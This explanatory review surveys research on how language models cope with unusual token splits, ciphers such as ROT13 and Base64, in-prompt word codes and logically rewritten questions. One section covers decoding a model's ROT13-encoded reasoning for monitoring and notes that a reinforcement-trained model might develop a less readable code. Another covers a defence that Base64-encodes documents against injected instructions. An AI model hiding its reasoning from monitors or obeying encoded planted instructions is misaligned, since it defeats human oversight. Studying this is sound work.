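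Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to get causal evidence of how a model combines the pieces of correctly spelled but unusually split words. For "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", which share their last piece, they copied the attention output at "or" in the second layer of Llama 2-7B from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Across all pairs with the same last piece, this one replacement closed 53 per cent of the gap between the normal result and a full reconstruction of the other word. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", it closed only 1 per cent, but replacing the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention thus brings information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

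The researchers found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested, though in some it extended over five to ten layers. The models do not always recover the split word. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as the intact token (a KL divergence of 0.05), but splitting it into "advance" + "d" led to continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". A person would probably find the second split more natural, so human intuition is a poor guide to which splits will disrupt a model's predictions.

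Models recover a word less reliably when its letters are changed than when it is only split unusually. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split ordinary words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the vectors of the input vocabulary. In Llama 2-7B, the closest vector was the original word's in over 80 per cent of cases at the best layer. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter instead, the rate fell to about 40 per cent. Removing the preceding text lowered the rates for split words only slightly, which agrees with the small effect of context on scrambled words.

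### How much performance survives an unusual split

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 English benchmarks, splitting the text either at random or into single characters. The table shows the average percentage of performance retained.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

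These averages overstate the models' robustness because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and the averages don't account for correct guesses. On Winogrande, which offers two options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 58.6 to 51.6 per cent with single characters. This counts as 88 per cent retention, though guessing would score about 50 per cent. Qwen scored only 46 per cent on Winogrande with normal tokens, so its retention there is uninformative. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, OLMo fell from 85.4 to 36.4 per cent. It retained 43 per cent of its accuracy but only 19 per cent of its margin above chance. Qwen is still robust on most tasks. On the harder ARC-Challenge, its accuracy fell only 2.6 points from 86.4 per cent.

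An unusual split can even improve performance. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting text into single characters raised accuracy on counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent, presumably because the model then receives the spelling directly.

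### Why instruction-tuned models cope better

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did much worse. Given a request in single characters, they produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". The researchers compared successive training stages and found that most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and responses.

To find out which part of this training matters, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of its output words that appear in a list of common English words. The share was 0.79 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.07 when they ran the instruction and response together without markers, and 0.18 when they kept the markers but used the first part of a response as the "instruction" and the rest as the reply. Replacing the chat format with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels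 did no harm. The model apparently has to learn that the request and the reply are separate turns, and that the reply need not imitate the style of the request.

Zheng and colleagues therefore suspected that base models understand the words but mistake them for misspellings, which they then imitate. In one test, they asked models to repeat a word split into single characters and correct any typing errors. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 per cent. In another test, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair. The misspelled word was canonically tokenized, and the correct one was split into characters. The base model scored 48.2 per cent and the tuned model 55.8 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

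The researchers conclude that both models recognise the words but wrongly detect misspellings in them. The scores show only that the models can barely distinguish the two cases, which would also happen if they treated both words as correctly spelled. The base models' garbled output makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible, since it looks like a continuation of badly spelled text.

### Differences between languages

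This robustness is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random cuts reduced performance by an average of 23.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. Llama therefore kept 76 per cent of its performance, compared with 88 per cent on the English benchmarks. When words were split into single characters, the losses rose to 41 per cent for Llama, 16 per cent for Qwen and 21 per cent for Gemma, so Qwen rather than Gemma lost the least.

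The effect of the task also depended on the model. On school arithmetic problems, random cuts reduced Llama's performance by 27.5 per cent, more than on any other task. Gemma's performance fell by only 7.9 per cent on these problems, but by nearly twice as much when it had to extract answers from a passage.

Unusual splits tended to reduce accuracy more in languages whose words already break into many tokens. English takes up a large share of the limited space in a multilingual vocabulary. Longer token sequences do not fully explain the losses, some of which remained when the researchers selected unusual splits of almost the same length as the canonical ones. On science questions, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 71.1 per cent in Hungarian, but by 0.1 percentage points in English and 0.2 in Chinese.

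Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions cut in many different ways. The best version raised average accuracy over all languages from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent with random cuts, but also from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent with normal tokens. The relative loss from random cuts stayed at about 8.6 per cent, so the training made the model better at the task without making it noticeably less sensitive to the cuts.

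### From recovered words to a followed instruction

A model could recover a word and then make no use of it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, a different team from the one that studied lexical task heads, tested this with multiple-choice questions in single characters. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any character position. Then they subtracted the direction for each such token from the hidden states at its characters, from a chosen layer onwards:

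h ← h − (h · w) w

Here w is the token's output vector, and the formula removes its direction completely if w has length one. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began late. Starting early also means intervening in more layers, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, preventing the characters of the same token from attending to one another in the early layers lowered both the recovery score and accuracy.

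Recovery does not predict accuracy well across models. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-2-9B recovered 97 per cent of the tokens at its best layer and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 54 per cent but lost 2.3 points, whereas Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70 per cent and lost 35.8. Timing partly explains this, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others too late to affect the answer. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy, but Yang and colleagues could not attribute the differences between families to any single feature of the models.

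These experiments show that models use recovered words to answer questions, but they don't show that models recover the instruction as a whole. Wei and colleagues scrambled long words from reading passages, not words that name a task. Ghosh and Jyothi cut up the entire prompt, including the instruction, but left the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's role, in normal tokens. For the multiple-choice tasks, the system prompt included the direction to respond with the letter of the correct answer, so part of the instruction was never disguised.

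A model can also recover the words of an instruction without being able to follow it. The base Llama model could repeat over 90 per cent of words split into single characters, but base models answered whole requests split this way with near-gibberish. A model does not need every word to identify the task. In "Gvie the oppstoie of the wrod: hot", it could find the task from "oppstoie" alone, as long as enough of that word survives. A letter-by-letter cipher would not leave enough of the word intact for this.

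A researcher could use the lexical task heads to test the effect of the scrambled instruction. The first step is to check whether the heads output "opposite" on the scrambled prompt, and the second is to replace their output with their average output on translation prompts. If the model stops giving antonyms and starts translating, the scrambled instruction was controlling the task through those heads.

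## Instructions in ciphers and encodings

A scrambled word keeps its letters and usually some recognisable pieces. ROT13 changes every letter, so a model can recover the word only if it knows the rule or can work it out. Anyone who knows the rule can restore the text exactly.

### Four ways to write "water"

In ROT13, "water" becomes "jngre". Leetspeak swaps some letters for digits that look like them, which gives "w4t3r". Morse code uses dots and dashes for each letter, so "water" becomes ".-- .- - . .-.". In all three, one can convert each letter without looking at the others.

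Base64, which programs use to send data through channels that accept only text, is different because it works on bits. It writes three characters at a time as 24 bits, splits these into four groups of six, and replaces each group with one of 64 symbols. "water" becomes "d2F0ZXI=". The groups of six don't line up with the letters, so the result depends on where the word starts. Adding a space before "water" changes the result to "IHdhdGVy".

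Encoded text also takes up more tokens, because tokenizer vocabularies are built mostly from ordinary text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured this with GPT-4's tokenizer. Text in a Caesar cipher, the family that includes ROT13, took about 2.5 times as many tokens as plain text. Morse took 6.9 times as many, and the Bacon cipher, which writes each letter as a pattern of five As and Bs, took 7.9 times as many. Although Morse and Bacon had similar token counts, models' success in deciphering them differed sharply. The study attributes this to how often each code appears in training data.

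Another result fits that explanation. Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that "a" becomes "z", is no more complicated than a Caesar shift. Yet *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did far worse with Atbash than with Caesar, and solved only 3.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems in Atbash.

### Writing single words in cipher

People who say that a model "understands" ROT13 may mean that it can decode "jngre" as "water", encode "water" as "jngre", or carry out an instruction written in ROT13. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another.

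Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, mostly tested whether models could write in cipher. They used ten ciphers and fifteen common words, such as "water", "horse" and "beautiful". In the translation task, the prompt named a cipher, gave three worked examples and asked for a word in that cipher. In the reverse-dictionary task, the prompt gave two examples and a short definition, and the model had to find the word and write it in cipher. The two tasks gave 30 prompts per cipher. The researchers told the models not to reason before answering, and counted only exact matches as correct.

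| Cipher | "water" | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | w4t3r | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | aterway | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Base64 | d2F0ZXI= | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift of 3) | zdwhu | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| ROT13 | jngre | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Atbash | dzgvi | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère (key "key") | gerov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Rail Fence (2 rails) | wtrae | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
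| Morse | .-- .- - . .-. | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 01110111 01100001 ... | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |

GPT-5 missed one prompt in 300. Of the three open models, Llama got 20 right, Gemma 53 and Qwen 66.

A model that scores zero may still convert some letters correctly. Gross and colleagues report that many of Llama's and Gemma's answers were wrong by only one or two characters, but exact matching counts these as failures. If a model converts each letter correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get a five-letter word right with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and "beautiful" with probability 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. Leetspeak also has no fixed standard, so a scorer that expects "w4t3r" would reject the equally valid "w473r".

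GPT-5 may also have had an advantage. The only step the researchers describe for preventing reasoning is telling the model in the prompt not to think, which may not stop a reasoning model. *Base64Bench* (2025), a test of Base64 ability, notes that users cannot completely switch off GPT-5's reasoning through OpenAI's API. Hidden reasoning could therefore explain some of the gap between 299 and 66 correct answers.

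### Reading and writing Base64

*Base64Bench* separately measures how well models encode and decode Base64 without tools. Each model has to do both for 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to long runs of random characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 per cent exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7 per cent, and GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting got 65.8 per cent. Many of the wrong answers were close, and when the author accepted those at least 95 per cent similar to the correct string, the two Claude models' scores rose to about 90 per cent. Most models decoded better than they encoded.

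These figures date from October 2025 and probably understate what the best models could do even then. They exclude Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because those models refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

A model might have memorised the Base64 forms of common words from web pages, but it can't have memorised random strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 42 per cent of the time and decoded them perfectly 58 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the encoding result would imply about 99.3 per cent accuracy per character. The author concludes that the larger models have learned something like an algorithm.

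That algorithm could still rely heavily on memorization. Each Base64 symbol depends on at most two neighbouring characters, so a table of fewer than 4,000 pairs would cover all letters and digits. The model would then only need to track its place in each group of three characters. Smaller models seem to depend on memorization much more, since Llama 3.1 8B could encode some common words but no random strings.

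### Following an instruction in cipher

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (April 2026), Sweigart sent several chat models one sentence in ROT13, asking them to call him Christopher if they understood it. The models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all called him Christopher, but a safety filter stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from answering.

All three successful models reasoned before they replied. In its reasoning, which users can see in full, DeepSeek first guesses that the text is in ROT13. It then converts the letters one by one, writes out the English sentence, and only afterwards considers what the user wants. The plain instruction is therefore in the model's context before the reply begins, and the model can follow it like any other instruction. One could test whether it does by changing "Christopher" to another name in the decoded sentence and seeing whether the reply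 changes too. A model that answers without reasoning has to decode and interpret the instruction inside its layers, so there is no English sentence to edit.

A model that can read an encoded instruction may follow it or just translate it. In *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024), Florian Hartmann observes that models tend to answer Base64 prompts instead of translating them, much as they do with questions in French or German. He suggests that models learned this default during instruction tuning.

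*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* describes a safeguard that converts outside documents to Base64 before the model receives them, which keeps the model from acting on instructions planted in them. However, the same encoding made a model get a maths problem wrong when the information it needed was in the encoded part. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model reading Base64 poorly, rather than from it treating the documents only as information.

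### From "water" to "w4t3r", layer by layer

Gross and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the words that an intermediate layer favours, to examine how the three open models convert a word. When Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, turned "water" into Leetspeak, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24. The model began to break it up at layer 28, and the Leetspeak characters appeared only in layers 31 and 32.

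At the first position of the answer, the lens showed "water" shrinking to "wat", then "wa", then "w". At the next position it showed "ate" and then "4". The second position is better evidence of a conversion, because "w" is the same in English and in Leetspeak. There the model seems to have continued the word after "w", narrowed the rest to one letter, and replaced that letter at the end.

The translation prompt contains the word "water", so the model could have copied it into the middle layers without needing it for the conversion. The reverse-dictionary task avoids this problem because the model has to find the word itself. In one example, Qwen began to form the word "table" at layer 27 and had it right at layer 32. It split the word up and converted it to Leetspeak in the last two of its 36 layers. Gemma, which has 42 layers, had the English word at layer 33 and the Leetspeak version at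 layer 40.

The researchers describe this task in two different ways. In their methods section, the model receives a definition and answers in cipher, but in their results section, it receives an enciphered word, such as "znpuvar", and answers "machine". The example with "table" ends in Leetspeak, so it fits the methods section. It's less clear which version their general statements about the task refer to.

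When the models translated from cipher into English, the logit lens showed the whole English word as one token, with no sign of separate letters. Gross and colleagues conclude that the models do not translate letter by letter in this direction. But they chose words that are single tokens in English, so the answer would naturally appear as a whole word. The models could also work letter by letter while reading the cipher, before the answer begins, or in a form that the lens cannot detect.

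Gemma's Base64 answers were an exception to the usual order, so English is not a necessary step in every conversion. The lens never showed the English word or any of its pieces, and the first two characters of the code appeared directly. Gemma may simply have memorised the codes for common words, which would also explain why it got 16 of 30 right in Base64 and none in ROT13.

Gross and colleagues applied the lens only to prompts that the models had answered correctly. Leetspeak accounted for 12 of Llama's 20 correct answers and 24 of Gemma's 53, so much of the evidence for those models comes from a cipher that leaves most letters unchanged. Applying the lens to wrong answers as well could show where the models fail. If the English word appeared as clearly before wrong answers as before correct ones, the models would be failing at the last step, when they convert the letters; otherwise, they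 would be failing earlier.

### Whether models store ciphers like languages

Earlier studies of multilingual models (Wendler et al., 2024; Schut et al., 2025) found a similar order. The middle layers favoured English words even when the model had to answer in another language, and that language appeared mainly in the last layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that a model handles a cipher much as it handles a foreign language.

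Researchers tested this idea with steering vectors. They encoded the Alpaca dataset's responses in ROT13 and computed a vector from the difference between the ROT13 and English versions. They then added the vector to Llama's hidden states in layers 7 to 14 while the model answered ordinary questions, identified words from their definitions, or responded to requests for text in cipher.

The model often answered in natural languages instead of ROT13, which suggests that the vector does not stand only for ROT13. Several of these languages are rare in training data. At a strength of 0.8, Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek each came up several times. At 1.0, the outputs included Lithuanian, Yiddish, Croatian and Khmer. None of these is among the eight languages Llama officially supports. The researchers also averaged the embeddings of 45 prompts for each of 16 languages and ten ciphers. The ciphers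 formed a cluster, and Inupiaq, Amharic and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) lay closer to it than German or French did.

These results have a simpler explanation. Subtracting English from ROT13 leaves everything that distinguishes the two, including that ROT13 is not English, is rare, and breaks into many short tokens. Many low-resource languages share these properties, so the vector may push the model away from English and towards unfamiliar text in general. Amharic supports this explanation because it has its own script and shares little with ROT13 except that both are rare in training data.

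Llama also got none of the 30 ROT13 prompts exactly right, so the vector was pushing it towards text it could not write reliably. Vectors built from shifts of 7 and 21 had similarly loose effects, producing ROT13, the Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, and various natural languages. Gross and colleagues think the model falls back on the shifts it knows best. If so, the vectors do not carry a particular rule for converting letters.

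A vector built from random letters would be a useful control. If it also made Llama write Welsh, the link to languages would have little to do with ciphers. The effect may be peculiar to Llama, since the outputs of Qwen and Gemma hardly changed until the researchers raised the strength to 20, and then became mostly random text. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o to identify the languages. It had a separate label for text that was described as being in a language but wasn't, but it may still have mislabeled short or garbled passages in languages it handles poorly.

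Evan Maunder informally tested how a model reads encoded text by giving it the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and comparing the hidden states at every layer. According to a forum comment by the *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) author, the hidden states converged in the early layers, stayed nearly identical through the middle and separated again at the end. Unrelated sentences can also have similar hidden states, so the test needs a comparison with sentences that mean something else. The author later made this comparison for two languages and found that by layer 10 the meaning of a sentence mattered more than its language, but the Base64 result remains anecdotal.

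There is thus fair evidence that models often use English as an intermediate step when they write in a cipher, but not that they store the cipher itself as a kind of language.

### Decoding a model's enciphered reasoning

The English step could be useful for monitoring, because someone who doesn't know the code could look for the English words inside the model. In December 2025, Fang and Marks tested this on whole passages in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They first prompted several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to reason in ROT13, but none could do it legibly. So they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 85,500 responses in which they had converted the reasoning to ROT13 and left the final answers in English.

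They then asked the model 50 questions about the capitals of American states. In one, it had to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, which requires identifying Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It got 72 per cent of the answers right. In its enciphered reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5 per cent of cases and the right state in 83.7 per cent, allowing for small spelling errors.

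While the model was writing a ROT13 word, the logit lens often showed the corresponding English word. This worked best near layer 58 of 80. In a second test, the researchers compared the hidden state for a plain-text name, such as "Sally Ride", with the hidden states during the enciphered reasoning. The similarity rose where the reasoning discussed that person, most clearly around layer 20. The model therefore seems to represent ideas much as it does in plain text and to form the English words in later layers.

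To reconstruct whole passages, Fang and Marks took the lens's top word at each position, dropped repetitions, and had a small Llama model turn the result into readable English. A larger Llama model then scored each reconstruction from 0 to 10 against the true reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and scores rose further when Fang and Marks kept only the words that the lens strongly favoured. They give these scores only in charts. The 72 per cent figure is the accuracy of the model's answers, not of the decoding.

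The reconstructions capture the general line of reasoning but contain errors that a reader could not spot without the original. Asked about the secretary of state in 2009, the model correctly reasoned about Hillary Clinton. The lens showed her name but also the fragment "Cond", which the small Llama model expanded into a claim that Condoleezza Rice held the office. The fragment could be a trace of an alternative the model considered, or just noise. In the Sally Ride example, the reconstruction gave her birthplace as Sacramento, although the model had only placed it in California.

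The test was also relatively easy. The training text was the original model's own reasoning put into ROT13, and the training adjusted the model only lightly. Fang and Marks point out that this may have encouraged the model to keep its English representations and convert them to ROT13 at the end. A model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning might not think in anything close to English. The researchers also did not alter the English representations to see whether the reasoning or the answer changed, so they showed that an observer can decode the reasoning but not that the model depends on the decoded words.

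### No complete trace of an enciphered instruction

No study appears to have traced an enciphered instruction through a model from ciphertext to finished task. Gross and colleagues gave their instructions in plain English, and so did Fang and Marks. Sweigart enciphered the instruction but examined only the models' output. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) proposes that models strip out filler characters, guess the cipher's shift, and map the result to the same concept as the plain text. The paper calls this "pure speculation" because the effect is strongest in large proprietary models, whose internals were not available to inspect.

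*ALICE* (2025) describes a network built only to solve substitution ciphers. One version has an output stage that explicitly represents the mapping between letters, so researchers can read the key directly from it. A general language model has no such component, and it also has to carry out the instruction after decoding it.

The main practical obstacle is finding a model that can follow the instruction without first writing it out in English, and whose hidden states researchers can access. Qwen 3 8B might manage with very short instructions, although it wrote only 5 of 30 single words correctly in ROT13. Leetspeak would be easier, but an instruction such as "Giv3 th3 0pp0sit3 of th3 w0rd: hot" leaves so many letters in place that the model could treat it as a misspelling. In that case, a successful trace would show how the model repairs misspelled words, not how it applies a cipher.

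## Replaced vocabulary and restated logic

ROT13 turns words into strings that have to be decoded, but a disguise can also consist entirely of ordinary words, if someone replaces the original words with unrelated ones or restates the same logic in a roundabout way. Accuracy often falls sharply on such prompts. A model may not recognise the task, or may recognise it but make a mistake in carrying it out, and the wrong answer can look the same in both cases.

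### Learning a word code from examples

Models have met ROT13 and Base64 in training, so success with those codes need not involve learning anything new. To avoid this, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, used random codes that existed only in the prompt. (This is not the Fang who decoded ROT13 reasoning with Marks.) "ICL" stands for in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt. Suppose the task is to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones:

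| Original review | One-to-one code | Non-reversible replacement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love this soap | I window this soap | I river this soap | positive |
| I hate this brush | I carpet this brush | I window this brush | negative |
| They love the smell | They window the smell | They carpet the smell | positive |
| We love this comb | We window this comb | We window this comb | ? |

In the one-to-one code, "window" always stands for "love". In the non-reversible version, each occurrence of a word gets a new random replacement, so "window" stands for "hate" in one review and "love" in another. The last review looks the same in both columns, but only the first column helps to interpret it.

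More formally, let h be the rule that gives an original review its label, and let c be the code. If the code is one-to-one, an inverse c⁻¹ exists, and the label of a coded review x′ is

label = h(c⁻¹(x′))

A model can therefore solve the task in principle by learning c⁻¹ from the examples. The random replacement has no inverse, so a model cannot learn one from any number of examples. Both versions leave the same words unchanged, so a model can guess equally well from "soap" or "smell" in either. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model gains from the code being consistent.

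The model may not be decoding anything. It could notice that reviews containing "window" tend to be positive without ever connecting the word with "love". Fang and colleagues made this easier by choosing, where they could, examples that contained the test item's replaced words. The gap therefore measures learning from the examples, but that includes both learning the code and learning a new cue for the label.

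The researchers gave only examples, with no instruction, and swapped words for others about equally common. The resulting text can be hard to read, as in "Allows us Swift hope", from a film review, where "Swift" stands for "to". They tested film reviews (SST-2), beauty product reviews (Amazon), HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four continuations, and WinoGrande, where it decides which of two nouns fills a blank. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 examples, first for the non-reversible version and then for the one-to-one code.

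| Dataset (chance level) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (50) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (25) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (50) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

On the reviews, every model gained between 3.0 and 7.6 points from the consistent code. The results on the other two datasets are less convincing. On WinoGrande, the researchers replaced only a tenth of the vocabulary, so there was little to learn, and no model gained more than 1.8 points. They also report OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with a test set of about 1,000 questions.

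Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on HellaSwag is the largest in the table, but some of it could come from comparing words within one question, without any learning from the examples. A consistent code turns "piano" into "titled" in both the question and the options, so a model can still match the two, while random replacement destroys the match. A code that stayed fixed within each question but changed between questions would separate the two effects.

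More examples widened the gap most clearly on the Amazon reviews, where it grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50 for Llama 3.1 8B. It did not grow steadily on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. The gap also did not grow with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate than the 8B model on both versions, but its gap on Amazon was only 4.3 points with 20 examples and 3.7 with 50. The larger model may get more information from the words that remain, leaving less for the code to add.

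### Whether the original words come back

Fang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 frequent words in the Amazon reviews and applied the logit lens one position before each replacement, where the model is predicting the next word. Then they computed

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its substitute

The most likely word has rank 1, so a positive difference means the model favours the substitute. With the one-to-one code, the difference in the later layers went from negative to positive as the substitutions accumulated. Random replacement produced no trend. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was beginning to understand the code.

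The model certainly came to predict the substitutes, but it may simply have been repeating them. Language models tend to repeat words that have already occurred in the prompt, and the random version had no regular substitute to repeat. Ruling this out would require checking that "window" becomes more likely only where "love" would fit.

Even then, the test would show only that the model can predict "window", not that it reads "window" as "love". Evidence of that would have to come from the hidden state at "window" itself, just as Kaplan and colleagues found the vector for "cats" at the last piece of a split word. Fang and colleagues tried other methods, including Patchscopes, but only the logit lens gave them usable results. They have good evidence that models learn something from a consistent code, but no evidence yet that the original words reappear inside the model.

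### Logically equivalent questions

A writer can also keep the vocabulary familiar but complicate the statement. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a test made up of 1,108 questions of four kinds.

| Task | Plain | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | If it rains, the ground gets wet | The ground does not stay dry whenever it rains |
| Family relations | father | great-grandfather's only grandson |
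| Number series | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn |
| Directions | 5 km north, 3 km east | 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west, 5 km north |

The logic problems in the test are much more convoluted than this example, because the rewriting instructions required at least four transformations per premise, such as double negation or turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". The family puzzles have two levels of rewording, and in the milder one "father" becomes "grandfather's only son". In the number series, some digits become planets, and others become sums of character codes or 32-character strings from a standard function called MD5. The published examples include the key.

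This table gives accuracy in per cent on plain and rewritten questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. The family puzzles are from the harder level.

| Model | Logic | Family | Numbers | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 → 56 | 52 → 45 | 77 → 60 | 64 → 44 |
| o4-mini | 92 → 68 | 69 → 41 | 60 → 57 | 62 → 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 → 61 | 42 → 19 | 55 → 53 | 59 → 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 → 69 | 49 → 21 | 28 → 6 | 29 → 17 |
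| GPT-4o | 86 → 74 | 57 → 27 | 24 → 4 | 29 → 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 68 | 51 → 19 | 15 → 2 | 52 → 41 |

Borah and colleagues summarise these results as average relative losses, which range from 21 per cent for o4-mini to 48 per cent for GPT-4o. These averages give a lot of weight to tasks that a model could already hardly do. Gemini's drop from 15 to 2 per cent on number series counts as a loss of 87 per cent, while GPT-5's drop of 42 points on logic counts as 43 per cent, even though it left GPT-5 close to guessing on true-or-false questions.

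Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from 27 to 19 per cent. Part of this reduction came from lower accuracy on plain logic, which fell from 98 to 82 per cent, while accuracy on rewritten logic rose only from 56 to 61 per cent. Some other figures look like copying errors. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini have the same scores on number series in every setting, and GPT-4o-mini's scores on plain and rewritten logic are identical throughout.

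### When the rewriting changes the question

A loss of accuracy on LogiQAte counts against the model only if the two versions of a question have the same answer. Some of the published examples are not equivalent, even though Borah and colleagues had two people check the versions and used an automatic theorem prover on the logic problems. They also report that two undergraduates scored up to 99 per cent on both versions.

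One of them rewrites "Humans are mammals" as the denial of an "if ... then" statement: it is false that, if something exists that is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The new sentence therefore claims that every human is a mammal, as the original does, but it also adds the claim that something exists that is not an animal.

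The researchers also print four questions that GPT-5 got wrong. In the original version of one, a game that sells over a million copies is sure to enter a Top 10 list. The rewritten premise makes those sales "a necessity" for staying on the list, so they are required but no longer sufficient. GPT-5 pointed this out and concluded that the game's place on the list did not follow. In another, the rewriting replaced "grandfather" with a phrase that means "father". This makes the boy in the puzzle the speaker's son, as GPT-5 answered, and not his brother. In the original version of a third, two walkers set off in opposite directions, but the rewritten version seems to omit this detail.

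Only the fourth is clearly GPT-5's own mistake. It had to find the missing number in 1, 2, 6, 15, ?, 56, 92, with two of the digits replaced with MD5 strings. It decoded the strings, identified the differences as square numbers, and calculated the missing number, 31. But it then continued the series and gave the next number, 141, as its answer.

Four examples are too few to show how common faulty rewrites are, but such rewrites may explain why GPT-5 lost more on logic than weaker models did. If a rewrite changes a premise, a model that interprets every negation literally will reason from the changed premise, while one that infers the intended meaning may still give the expected answer. The theorem prover would not detect these errors if it compared the formulas and the error was in the English sentence.

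### Memorisation and falling confidence

Borah and colleagues ran two measurements on Llama 3.1 8B to find out why models fail. The first, Min-K%++, is a method for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. It checks whether the model gave the least likely tokens in the text more probability than one would expect for new text. The researchers report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen text from one group above a randomly chosen text from the other. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

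On the logic problems, the AUROC was 49–53 per cent for plain questions and 56–59 per cent for rewritten ones. On the family puzzles, it rose from 55–60 per cent to about 62 per cent at the first level and 82 per cent at the second. The researchers conclude that rewriting makes the model rely more on memorised patterns.

But the rewritten questions were produced for this test, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. The plain ones came from public datasets and puzzle sites, so they should be more familiar to it. The score may reflect stock phrases such as "great-grandfather's only grandson", which recur throughout the rewritten set. In any case, the score describes how the model predicts the text of a question and is not direct evidence of how it arrives at an answer.

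The second measurement follows the model's confidence through the layers. At each layer l, the researchers took the log-probability of every token in the question, given the tokens before it, and averaged over the T tokens:

confidence at layer l = (1/T) · Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens, hidden state at layer l)

In the last layers, 28 to 31, confidence on the family puzzles was 50 to 75 per cent lower for the rewritten versions. On the logic problems, confidence rose over 80 per cent less for rewritten questions than for plain ones. Borah and colleagues conclude that rewriting disrupts the layers that produce the correct answer.

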